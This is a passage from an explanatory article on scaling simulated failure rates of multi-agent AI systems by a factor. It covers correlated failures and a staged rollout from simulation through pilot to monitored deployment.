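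Multiplying a high rate by a factor can also give a result above 100%. For example, 30% multiplied by 5 is 150%. Multiplying the odds by 5 instead gives about 68%, but the operator still has to choose the factor.

The right factor may also be far larger than people would expect. In Bajaj and colleagues' experiment, the small model rejected between 5% and 64% of the same applications, depending only on the order of the agents. A rejection is not necessarily a failure, but if a failure rate varied as much, it would take a factor of almost 14 to cover a change that many developers would consider trivial. No fixed factor is safe near a tipping point, such as the critical share in the naming game.

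Multiplying a simulation's failure rate by some factor leaves two other errors uncorrected. First, the simulation may rank two designs wrongly, and applying the same factor to both doesn't change their order. Second, a single rate doesn't show whether failures happen separately or together. If each of 1,000 agents fails on 1% of days and the failures are independent, the operator can expect about ten a day. If the agents are copies that fail together, all 1,000 fail at once on about one day in a hundred, which could be far more dangerous even though the rate is the same.

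Besides using the factor n, Reid and colleagues recommend moving from simulation to an isolated test environment, then to a small pilot and finally to full use with monitoring. They also advise deliberate attacks to find rare failures. The pilot can also be used to estimate n. If a failure occurs in 2% of simulated tasks and 6% of pilot tasks, n was 3 for that system, and an operator could start from 3 for a similar one. That estimate may still be too low, because people usually supervise a pilot more closely than the finished system and may catch problems before anyone counts them. Without such measurements, p × n is best treated as a limit that an operator sets for planning, and only for failures that the simulation can produce and whose rate changes gradually.
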